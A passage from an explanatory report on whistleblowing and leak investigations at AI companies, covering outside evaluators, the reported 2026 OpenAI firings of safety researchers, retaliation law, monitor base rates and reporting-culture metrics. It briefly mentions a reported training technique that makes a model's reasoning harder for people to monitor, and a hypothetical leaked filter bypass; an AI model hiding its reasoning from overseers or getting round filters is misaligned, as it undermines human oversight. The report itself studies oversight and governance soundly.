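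A company could reduce the problem by signing a contract that guarantees an evaluator access for three years, even if the company dislikes a finding. The contract could also let the evaluator choose some of the questions. Someone other than the company should decide whether to investigate serious incidents, just as American air-crash investigators don't need an airline's permission to examine the wreckage. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and METR says it already gives the AI Office technical help. In the United States, Mowshowitz backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and see the full November report. A committee could read it in a closed session, as the intelligence committees do with secret complaints.

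Security staff worry that each new outside reader could leak information or be hacked. METR is an attractive target because it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believed the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

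The security risk depends mainly on where the evaluator keeps the secrets. During the Hugging Face investigation, the team worked at OpenAI's offices, and METR's six staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's equipment. If the raw logs never leave the company's computers, someone who hacks the evaluator gets its notes and drafts but not the logs. Evaluators also add few readers. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so six evaluators would add at most 3 percent.

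An evaluator who has seen one lab's training methods will still know them when visiting the next, so a company can fairly ask for separate teams, or for a gap of some months before the same person examines a competitor. Too many such conditions would leave very few qualified people, since the field is small and the best evaluators are useful partly because they have seen how several labs work. For most safety questions, evaluators don't need the training methods. To check the engineer's claim, an evaluator would need the test logs, the published framework and an hour with each of the five people on her team.

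## Investigating a suspected leak without punishing a report

Employees who work with outside evaluators often have to decide what to tell them. If a company secret then appears in the news, investigators will look first at the people who talk to outsiders most, and in an AI company many of them work on safety. The company has good reason to look for the source, because the next leak could include a working attack or the model weights. But if it punishes the wrong person, or uses a minor breach to get rid of someone who complained, other employees will learn to keep quiet about their own concerns.

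### The OpenAI dismissals in order

On September 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information wrote about a secret technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model. The technique is said to improve the model's performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak and began an investigation to find the source.

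OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a program manager on the safety team. Some of the three had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the other person in the chats as Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

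| Date (2026) | Event | Agreed, alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | The article on Astra appears | Agreed; its source is unknown, and the three deny being it |
| September | OpenAI's security team asks the three to unlock their personal phones and show their Signal chats | Alleged, in the Journal's report |
| September | The team finds disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt | Alleged; what the messages contained is unknown |
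| By October 1 | OpenAI fires all three | Agreed |
| October 8 | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies | Agreed |
| October 9 | OpenAI replies that it fired them for a "breach of trust" | Agreed; which policies they broke is unknown |
| October 29 | Twenty House Democrats send OpenAI 11 sets of questions, due November 13 | Agreed; whether OpenAI answered is unknown |

By early December, no lawsuit, National Labor Relations Board charge or reply to the lawmakers appears to have become public. The researchers have until about April 1, 2027, to file a charge with the board.

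OpenAI has given only general reasons for the firings. It said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that some of the sensitive information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

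The three researchers each describe a different accusation. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. Balesni said he lost his job for talking too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak and colleagues also mentioned a rumor about a shared board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

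### The best case for each side

OpenAI doesn't have to prove who spoke to The Information to justify the firings. A search for one leak can turn up other violations, and a company may act on those. An employee who removes what he considers sensitive from a document before sharing it may be making a decision that belongs to someone else. If he uses messages that delete themselves, the company also can't check what he sent. OpenAI had other reasons to be nervous, including the recent arrest of one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room, as Free Press Journal reported. The company can't easily explain in public which technical details went to whom without revealing more about them.

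The researchers' best argument is that the company had asked them to do this work. According to their letter, Korbak followed OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni checked in with his managers and discussed his work with board members and top executives. Wang had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. It didn't, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. The three added that they had no motive to leak the Astra article because it had damaged their own work on limiting models that people can't monitor. That is plausible, though people can leak something without foreseeing that it will damage their own work.

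The main disagreement is over whether the policies were clear. Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule about sensitive information but no clear rule about what Korbak could tell METR. A dated policy on sharing with evaluators would largely settle his case. The IT department's records would show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed. If she did, dismissal looks like a harsh penalty for a mistake she reported herself. Balesni's case may be the hardest to settle, because the deleted messages may have included some that could have cleared him.

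Nolan reported that Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who doubts that the law protects disclosures to outside safety groups, wanted more facts before judging whether the firings were right. If Korbak's conversations with METR were part of his job, he didn't need whistleblower law to permit them. But most American employees work "at will", so an employer can fire them for a mistaken or unfair reason as long as the reason isn't illegal. The researchers' better legal argument would be that OpenAI fired them for something the law does protect, such as safety warnings they had given inside the company. The Journal reported that the researchers had campaigned internally to keep AI systems' workings visible.

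### Two earlier firings at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board about weak security before the company fired him in 2024. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported his dismissal and a colleague's.

*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), summarizes Aschenbrenner's side. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. When he asked what was secret in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. The company had found the document by going through his communications. It also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he couldn't remember whom he had sent it to.

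He had already received an official warning for sending his security memo to the board, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again. If that was the reason, the alleged leak alone would have led only to a warning. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to the firing.

The second case did not involve a leak. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The product was AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

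Records could help a good deal in showing whether this firing was retaliation, so Sayidali and colleagues were too pessimistic when they argued that almost no one could prove it was. An investigator could check whether the colleague complained before or after the fired executive objected to the launch, who encouraged the complaint, and what happened to other executives accused of similar conduct. Outsiders can't see those records, though, and a discrimination complaint can be true even if the person accused also opposed a launch.

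### How courts decide the real reason

When a worker has both broken a rule and raised a concern, American courts usually apply a two-step test. The worker must first show that the protected act played some part in the punishment. The employer can then try to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Versions of the test differ mainly in how strong the employer's proof must be.

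| Decision | Law | What the worker must show | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wright Line* (1980) | National Labor Relations Act | Protected activity was a motivating factor | It would probably have done the same anyway |
| *Lawson v. PPG* (2022) | California Labor Code 1102.5 | The report was a contributing factor | The same, by clear and convincing evidence |
| *Murray v. UBS* (2024) | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The report was a contributing factor | The same, by clear and convincing evidence |

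In *Wright Line*, a company fired an inspector who had campaigned for a union, citing time sheets that didn't match where he had been. The National Labor Relations Board ruled for him, partly because the company had not usually fired people for similar discrepancies. Past penalties are often the best evidence of what an employer would have done without the union activity or report.

Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through a chain of hardware stores. He reported that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong color so that PPG wouldn't have to buy it back from the stores. PPG said it fired him for poor performance. California's Supreme Court ruled that Lawson didn't have to prove this explanation false, since an employer can have both a legitimate reason and an illegal one.

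Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant reports he had to certify as independent. UBS later fired him. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he didn't have to prove the bank meant to retaliate, only that his report contributed to its decision. So an employer can break the law by firing a whistleblower without any hostility, for example because her reports make her awkward to work with. But in 2025, thirteen years after Murray lost his job, an appeals court threw out the jury verdict in his favor because the judge had let jurors count anything that "tended to affect" the decision, a standard the court thought too loose.

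Suppose the safety engineer who reported the skipped test had also emailed a secret training method to her home account. The evidence makes it 60 percent likely that her company would have fired her for the email alone. The company would win under *Wright Line*, which requires only that this be more likely than not. It would lose under the other two tests, which require "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that it must be highly probable. California also presumes retaliation under section 1102.5 if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut this.

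Under California's test, the remark Aschenbrenner described would be strong evidence, since OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired him, not just disciplined him, even without the memo. But he would have difficulty proving that the law protected the memo, because Section 1102.5 covers reports of lawbreaking, and poor security against foreign spies may not break any law.

An employer's honest mistake about misconduct can also make a firing illegal. In *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), a company fired two union organizers after hearing that they had threatened to use dynamite. Managers believed the story, but it was false, and the Supreme Court ruled the firings illegal. The ruling covers alleged misconduct during protected activity, so it could apply if a company fired an employee it wrongly believed had leaked a secret while circulating a petition about workloads.

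Another risk is that someone acting in good faith punishes a report because they were given false evidence. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a manager responded to an employee's report of wrongdoing by building a false case that her work was poor. The person who dismissed her believed it. The UK Supreme Court treated the manager's hidden reason, the employee's report, as the real reason for the dismissal. An independent investigator therefore needs the original evidence, not only a summary from a manager whom the suspect has accused.

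### Why most people a monitor flags are innocent

Investigations often start with software that looks for unusual downloads, messages or contacts. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are leaking secrets, and its software flags 90 percent of the leakers and 1 percent of everyone else.

In a group of 5,000 people that includes five leakers, the monitor would flag 4.5 of the leakers on average, along with 1 percent of everyone else, or about 50 people. Each of the roughly 54 people flagged would have about an 8 percent chance of being guilty, even though the monitor looks very accurate.

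Running the monitor every month would put more honest staff under suspicion. If each month's errors are independent, about 11 percent of them, or nearly 570 people, would be suspected at least once in a year.

The false flags probably won't be spread evenly across staff, either. Suppose 100 of the honest staff work with outside evaluators, and the monitor wrongly flags 20 of them because of their unusual contacts. It would also flag 49 of the other honest staff, so this group would account for 29 percent of the false suspicions while making up 2 percent of the workforce.

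An investigator can improve the odds that a flagged person is guilty by first finding out who knew the secret. If an article contains a detail that only 200 employees had seen, and one of them leaked it, the same monitor would have a 90 percent chance of flagging the leaker and would also flag about two innocent people. Each person flagged would then have about a 31 percent chance of being guilty. That is a good reason to look further, but far too little to fire someone. The calculation also assumes that the leaker works for the company, but the source could be a supplier, an investor or an evaluator.

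A careful company doesn't fire anyone on a monitoring alert alone, but uses the alert to start an inquiry. However, an inquiry that reads all of a person's messages will often find some broken rule, especially if the rules are vague. If a monitor flags 50 people who had no part in the leak, and half of them have at some point sent a document to the wrong place, a thorough search will find 25 rule-breakers who aren't the leaker. The company should ask whether it would have punished those people if the monitor had never flagged them.

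### Monitoring and personal phones

US labor law forbids employers to spy on protected concerted activity, or to give workers the impression that they are doing so. A company may keep ordinary security logs and observe what staff do openly. It risks breaking the law if it searches messages for words like "union" or "petition", or starts watching a group because its members have complained about their hours. In 2020, prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally spying on employees who were organizing. Two years later, the Board's general counsel proposed broader limits on electronic monitoring, but the office withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the change of administration.

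Employers have wide freedom to search their own laptops and accounts, as long as they have told staff they may do so. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court ruled that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged, because she had sent them from a work account that the company had warned her it might inspect. An engineer who wants advice about a safety report should therefore use her own phone and email.

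California gives personal phones more protection. Section 980 of its Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff for passwords to personal accounts, or asking them to open those accounts in the employer's presence. The statute's definition of social media includes text and instant messages, so it probably covers Signal. Employers may still request personal content that they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation, provided they use it only for that purpose.

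OpenAI could probably rely on the exception to ask for particular chats with Greenblatt if it had evidence that they contained company secrets. It would have a harder time justifying a general search of an unlocked phone. The state constitution's right to privacy also applies to private companies, and courts weigh how far a search intrudes against the reason for it. An employee's consent may not help the company much if she would lose her job for refusing. In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone* (2009), restaurant managers in New Jersey got a password from a hostess and used it to read a private online group where staff complained about work. She testified that she feared trouble if she refused, and a jury found that the managers had no valid authorization.

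Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of guilt. They limit what someone who steals a phone can read, so a careful security researcher may use them out of habit. But they are a poor choice for official business, because they destroy the record that would protect both the employee and the company. The company should give staff an approved encrypted channel that keeps messages for talking to evaluators, and tell them in advance to use it.

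Two scandals show how company leaders can mishandle an investigation. In 2006 the chair of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard wanted to find out which director was leaking to the press. Investigators working for the company impersonated directors and journalists to get their telephone records. They found the source, but the chair resigned and the company paid $14.5 million to settle with California. In 2016 Jes Staley, chief executive of the British bank Barclays, told his security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticizing a senior hire. They failed, and regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018. Hewlett-Packard used illegal means to find a real leaker, while Staley should not have tried to identify the writer at all, because the letter had gone to people who were supposed to receive such concerns.

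### Documents taken as evidence

Whistleblowers often copy documents because they fear nobody will believe them otherwise. Courts have not given them a general right to do this, and instead look at how the employee got the documents, how many she took, who received them and whether she needed them to prove her claim.

Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defense contractor General Dynamics, copied almost 11 gigabytes of files before suing over alleged fraud. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The court left open the possibility that a whistleblower could take documents she reasonably needed, but found that Cafasso had copied far too indiscriminately to qualify for such an exception.

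Charles Erhart, an auditor at a bank in San Diego, copied documents that he believed showed wrongdoing and went to federal regulators. The bank sued him. In 2017 a judge refused to rule out his defense that public policy protected his actions, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million for retaliation. He had seen many of the documents during his audit work, which made copying them easier to defend than copying files from a restricted folder.

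A company can sometimes punish an employee for copying confidential documents but not for the use of those copies in a lawsuit. Joyce Quinlan, a personnel manager in New Jersey, copied about 1,800 pages for her discrimination lawsuit. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that her employer could fire her for taking a confidential document, but not for her lawyer's use of it in the case. An employer that knows about both the taking and the use will have to show which one it was punishing.

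An AI company employee is usually safest giving a lawyer or an official a few relevant pages that she already had permission to read. She should not copy model weights or a folder of working attacks. If the company lets her submit evidence through its reporting channel and gives her a receipt, as suggested earlier, she has much less reason to copy anything, and the company has a stronger case against someone who does.

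### A procedure for suspected leaks

A company could adopt these rules before it next suspects a leak:

> Security staff may immediately suspend a suspect's access to sensitive systems, but the suspect stays on full pay and the suspension does not count as discipline. An investigator who reports to the board's safety committee runs the inquiry, and nobody the suspect has criticized may direct it or choose the evidence. The investigator first lists who had the information, including outsiders, and then searches company systems. The investigator may ask to see a personal conversation only if specific evidence points to it, and the employee may have a lawyer present. Nobody may try to find out who made a protected report. Before any discipline, a lawyer outside the inquiry checks whether the employee has raised a safety concern, organized with colleagues or worked with an evaluator in the past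 year. If so, the company must explain in writing why it would impose the same penalty on someone who had done none of these things. The employee then receives the accusation in writing, with the rule, the date it took effect and the evidence, and has ten days to answer. The company compares the proposed penalty with what it did about similar breaches in the past three years, and explains any difference. The employee may appeal to three people who took no part in the decision, one of whom she chooses. They answer within 30 days, and she loses no equity in the meantime.

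The first rule deals with the most serious objection, that a spy could copy the company's files while lawyers review the case. Cutting off access protects the secret immediately, so the decision about the employee's job can wait a few weeks. A suspension can still damage someone's reputation, and a manager could use it as a punishment, so the board should review any that lasts longer than a month.

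The fourth rule could create a list of whistleblowers, which would be dangerous if misused. The lawyer should therefore keep the details confidential and tell the decision-makers only whether they need to write the explanation. That still reveals something, but less than having a department head search for complaints about himself. Some employees who expect to be fired may also file a report as insurance. The rule wouldn't protect them, since the company can still impose any penalty it would have imposed without the report.

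Company lawyers will dislike written reasons because a fired employee can use them in court, but leaving the reasons unwritten is also risky. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over METR, while the company's public statements don't mention METR. Without a document, neither he nor OpenAI can prove what he was told. If the evidence contains hazardous detail or a trade secret, the company can put that material in an annex that the employee and her lawyer read on a secure computer.

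The last rule matters most to people whose shares are about to vest. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before he would have earned equity worth nearly $1 million, then offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, which he refused to do. Whatever the reason for the timing, a company that pauses the vesting date during an appeal can't gain by firing someone early.

Suppose that two weeks after the safety engineer wrote to the attorney general, a newspaper reports that her company skipped its final biology test. The monitor flags her because she copied files to an encrypted drive. The investigator's list has about 30 people, including her team, the compliance office, the board and several state officials. The lawyer outside the inquiry confirms that she gave the drive to the attorney general's specialist, which her contract allows. The investigator then drops that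 part of the case without learning what was on the drive.

The search of company systems also finds that she emailed the training method to her home account. That is a breach, and her report did not require it. Four other people have done the same in the past three years and each received a written warning, so she receives one too and can appeal it. If the investigator can't identify the newspaper's source, the company closes the case without blaming anyone.

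## Measuring whether the rules work

Boards usually judge secrecy rules by counts such as the number of employees caught leaking. Each count depends on both how often something happened and how often anyone found out. For example, if an investigator fails to find a newspaper's source, the number of employees caught leaking stays the same even though somebody leaked.

### Why low numbers are hard to read

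Suppose staff at each of two companies notice 50 problems in a year. Staff at the first company report 40 of them, and staff at the second report five. A director who sees only the number of reports would probably praise the second company's managers, even though 45 problems there went unreported.

An article published by NAVEX Global (2018), which runs reporting hotlines, described leadership teams whose goal was zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it.

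Executives may also misjudge how safe their staff feel. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees. Three in ten employees feared retaliation if they reported harmful or unethical AI behavior internally, while 90 percent of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The survey covered businesses in general rather than AI developers. Both figures could be accurate if executives were thinking of the typical employee, who may have nothing to report.

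Leak counts leave out leaks that the company hasn't discovered. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. If the allegation is true, any count OpenAI made before the discovery was too low.

Better detection can also skew the count of leaks. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and documents to identify who had access to leaked information, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* Such a tool finds people who talk to reporters, but not a spy whose employer never publishes anything, so embarrassing leaks may dominate the count while the most dangerous ones go unnoticed.

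### What hotline records show

The best evidence that more reports can be a good sign comes from a 2020 study of internal hotlines by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They used nearly two million reports that NAVEX had handled for about 1,000 public companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. The reports concerned matters such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. The researchers measured how actively each company used its hotline, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with later lawsuits and settlements.

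In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two professors gave figures from an earlier version of the study. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one that gets more hotline use than five in six others.

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits at the busier company | Total settlements at the busier company |
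|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9 percent fewer | 8.9 percent lower |
| Three years | 6.9 percent fewer | 20.4 percent lower |

If the average company paid $100 million in settlements over three years, one with a busier hotline would pay about $80 million. Stubben and Welch also found no evidence that heavier hotline use was associated with more reports to regulators, which should reassure executives who fear that encouraging complaints will lead staff to go to the government.

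They attribute this to managers hearing about problems early enough to fix them. They point out that if reports simply reflected how many problems a company had, companies with more reports should also have had more lawsuits. But good management could produce the same pattern even if the hotlines had no effect, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. More profitable companies did use their hotlines more, and companies with weaker corporate governance used them less.

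The study therefore gives an AI company's board a good reason not to treat a rise in reports as bad news, but it doesn't show that a hotline prevents disasters. Lawsuits usually follow harm that somebody has noticed, whereas a skipped biology test may harm nobody for years. The researchers also had no names or text from individual reports, so they couldn't check whether a particular warning was right.

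A busy hotline also doesn't guarantee that a company treats the people who use it fairly. In 2016, employees of MiMedx, a medical company, reported improper sales accounting to its officials. The company denied the allegations and sued two of the employees, but a long internal investigation later confirmed misconduct, as Audit Analytics described. A yearly total of reports would have counted their warning the same as one that managers took seriously.

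### What workers wrote after states limited NDAs

Hotline records can't show what people would have said if their contracts had allowed it. In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied this through laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. They examined millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, to see whether the reviews changed more in industries where NDAs are more common.

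The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) found that average ratings fell by about 6 percent after the laws passed, mostly because of companies that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose 24 percent. Reviewers wrote roughly 8 percent more about their employers' faults but no more about their employers' strengths, and were less likely than before to hide details about themselves.

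Other research suggests that a company's visible record, including its ratings, can get worse while the company improves. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that workplace safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs. Inspections prompted by whistleblowers also increased substantially, according to research by Cheng and colleagues that *Building Human Capital* cites.

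This matters for AI companies because many are based in California and have used broad confidentiality terms. But Glassdoor reviews are voluntary and mostly describe what it is like to work somewhere. The laws also covered only unlawful conduct. The study can't show how many engineers keep quiet about a lawful but dangerous model, or whether some would reveal hazardous capability information under looser contracts.

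### Surveys and ratings of AI companies

There is much less evidence from AI companies. AIWI runs an anonymous survey that asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know about. As of early December 2026, AIWI does not appear to have published results or a sample size.

The survey's results will need careful reading because respondents choose to take part. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 staff, or 20 percent, are afraid to report. If 5 percent of those staff and 20 percent of the others respond, only about 6 percent of respondents will be afraid. If the survey mainly attracts people with grievances and the response rates are reversed, the figure will be 50 percent.

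Protecting respondents makes these errors harder to correct. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so AIWI may be unable to compare companies. It verifies that respondents work at a lab partly by asking questions only insiders could answer. It promises to collect no metadata but also describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee who notices the contradiction may abandon the survey.

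AIWI has also interviewed insiders. *Call on AI Companies* quotes one who felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. That is a good reason to put the question to a random sample of staff.

The published cases have a different bias. AIWI reviewed more than 70 and chose 22, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous ones. In all six named cases, something changed at the company afterward, but warnings that changed nothing are less likely to become well known. The collection also can't include problems that a manager fixed quietly after one email.

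The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The researchers used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave a 0 where they had no information.

| Company | Overall | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Oversight and quality checks | AI safety provisions |
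|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. All nine companies scored 0 on both measuring whether their systems work and checking for retaliation during the year after an investigation. They may do some of this privately, but outsiders have no evidence of it.

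A good score reflects a company's policy rather than its behavior. The Institute raised Google's score from 7 to 9 out of 10 for exempting safety reports from NDAs, four months before Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism became public. A company can exempt safety reports and still forbid other criticism. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so OpenAI's score doesn't reflect the company's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn.

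The Institute found no public record of whistleblowing disputes or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, three of the companies with the weakest policies. It also knew of no recent incidents at Anthropic, which had the highest score. A lack of known incidents therefore does not show whether a company's policy is strong or weak.

The Institute's standard for a healthy reporting culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That is a reasonable start, but a company with 2,000 staff could meet it while 600 people were afraid or unsure. The standard also treats a low number of public leaks as a good sign, which makes sense only if the company can show that staff are raising concerns internally.

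### Seven paired measures

A company can make its numbers harder to misread by pairing each one with another that would expose a false success.

| Measure | Read it with | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Median time to resolution | Few reports although staff have seen problems; or quick closures without checking the evidence |
| Secrecy markings challenged | Share overturned | No challenges; or reviewers overturn most of them |
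| Contracts sampled | Share with a forbidden clause | Any such clause; or a sample of new contracts only |
| Staff who can name a lawful outside recipient | Staff who would feel safe using one | Many can't name one; or they can but wouldn't dare |
| Test reports sent through the channel | Share that reach the right person on time | A report disappears or reaches the accused manager |
| Confirmed leaks, by kind of information | Share of practice thefts detected | No known leaks and poor detection |
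| Reporters who have left or lost pay a year later | The same figure for similar colleagues | Reporters do clearly worse |

Checking a sample of contracts takes little work. If 5 percent of contracts contain an old gag clause, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample should include the contracts of former employees and long-serving staff.

To test a reporting channel, an auditor submits an invented safety problem and tells only the board's reviewer that it is fake. If a channel loses one report in five, three tests have about an even chance of missing the fault, while ten have an 89 percent chance of catching it. Investigators may resent spending time on an invented case, so the auditor can end each test once the report reaches the right person. The invented report should never accuse a real employee.

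Similarly, in a practice theft, hired testers try to copy harmless dummy files out of the company, and the board learns how many attempts the security team noticed. These tests are better evidence about copied files than about secrets that people reveal in conversation, so the company should not apply the results to every kind of leak.

A year after employees report concerns, someone outside management should check what happened to them. Public examples are a poor substitute. Neel Nanda, who signed the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter while working at Google DeepMind, still leads a research team there, according to AIWI. But the other six named signatories were former employees, and outsiders don't know what happened to the four anonymous signatories who then worked at OpenAI. The lawyer who already keeps confidential records of protected reports could do this check and give the board only totals,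 though these will leave out anonymous reporters.

Managers will manipulate these measures if their bonuses depend on them. A target for more reports would produce trivial ones, and a target for speed would lead managers to close cases carelessly. The board should use the measures to decide what to examine, not to set pay. It could also publish yearly totals of reports and outcomes. The Institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics. Detection rates should stay private, since a thief could use them to judge how likely the company is to notice a theft.

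### A silent company and a noisy one

Two hypothetical AI companies have 2,000 employees each. Each company surveys a random sample of 200 employees, and 20 say they saw a safety problem worth reporting in the past year. This implies that about 200 people at each company saw one.

| Result over one year | Silent company | Noisy company |
|---|---|---|
| Reports; median time to resolution | 4; 140 days | 60; 25 days |
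| Markings challenged; overturned | 0; none | 80; 24 |
| Contracts sampled; with a forbidden clause | 60; 21 | 60; 1 |
| Staff sampled; able to name a lawful outside recipient | 200; 44 | 200; 170 |
| Staff sampled; who would feel safe using one | 200; 30 | 200; 150 |
| Test reports sent; arrived properly | 10; 4 | 10; 9 |
| Confirmed leaks | 3, all news stories about company plans | 8: five about plans, two about training methods, one filter bypass |
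| Practice thefts; detected | 10; 2 | 10; 8 |
| Named reporters; left within a year | 4; 2 | 40; 5 |

About as many people saw problems at the silent company as at the noisy one, but the silent company received at most one report for every 50 of them, compared with about one for every three at the noisy company. A director who saw only the reports and confirmed leaks would still prefer the silent company. Forbidden clauses in its contracts help to explain why so few people reported problems. If 21 of 60 sampled contracts contain such a clause, about 700 of its 2,000 staff probably have one.

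Accounting for detection also changes the leak figures. If each company notices real leaks as often as practice thefts, the silent one had about 15 leaks and the noisy one about 10. But ten practice thefts give only a rough estimate of a company's detection rate. If the silent company detects 40 percent of leaks, it had about seven or eight, fewer than the noisy company. Its board can be much more confident that its detection is poor than that it has more leaks than the noisy company.

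Two of the silent company's four reporters left within a year. If 12 percent of similar staff normally leave in a year, the chance that two or more of the four would have left anyway is about 7 percent. The board should find out why each one left, though the departures don't prove retaliation. At the noisy company, five departures out of 40 is about the normal rate.

The noisy company has problems too. Reviewers overturned 30 percent of the markings that staff challenged, so some teams are probably marking too much as secret. The leaked bypass may be more dangerous than all the leaked plans at both companies combined. If most of the company's 60 reports were about one unsafe project that managers refused to stop, it could be the more dangerous company despite its better channel, though its board would at least know which project to stop.

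The silent company should start by releasing staff from the forbidden clauses and repairing its reporting channel. If this works, the company will probably receive many more reports the following year, and better detection may raise its leak count too. The board should write down this prediction beforehand so that nobody can later cite the increase as a reason to bring back the old rules.
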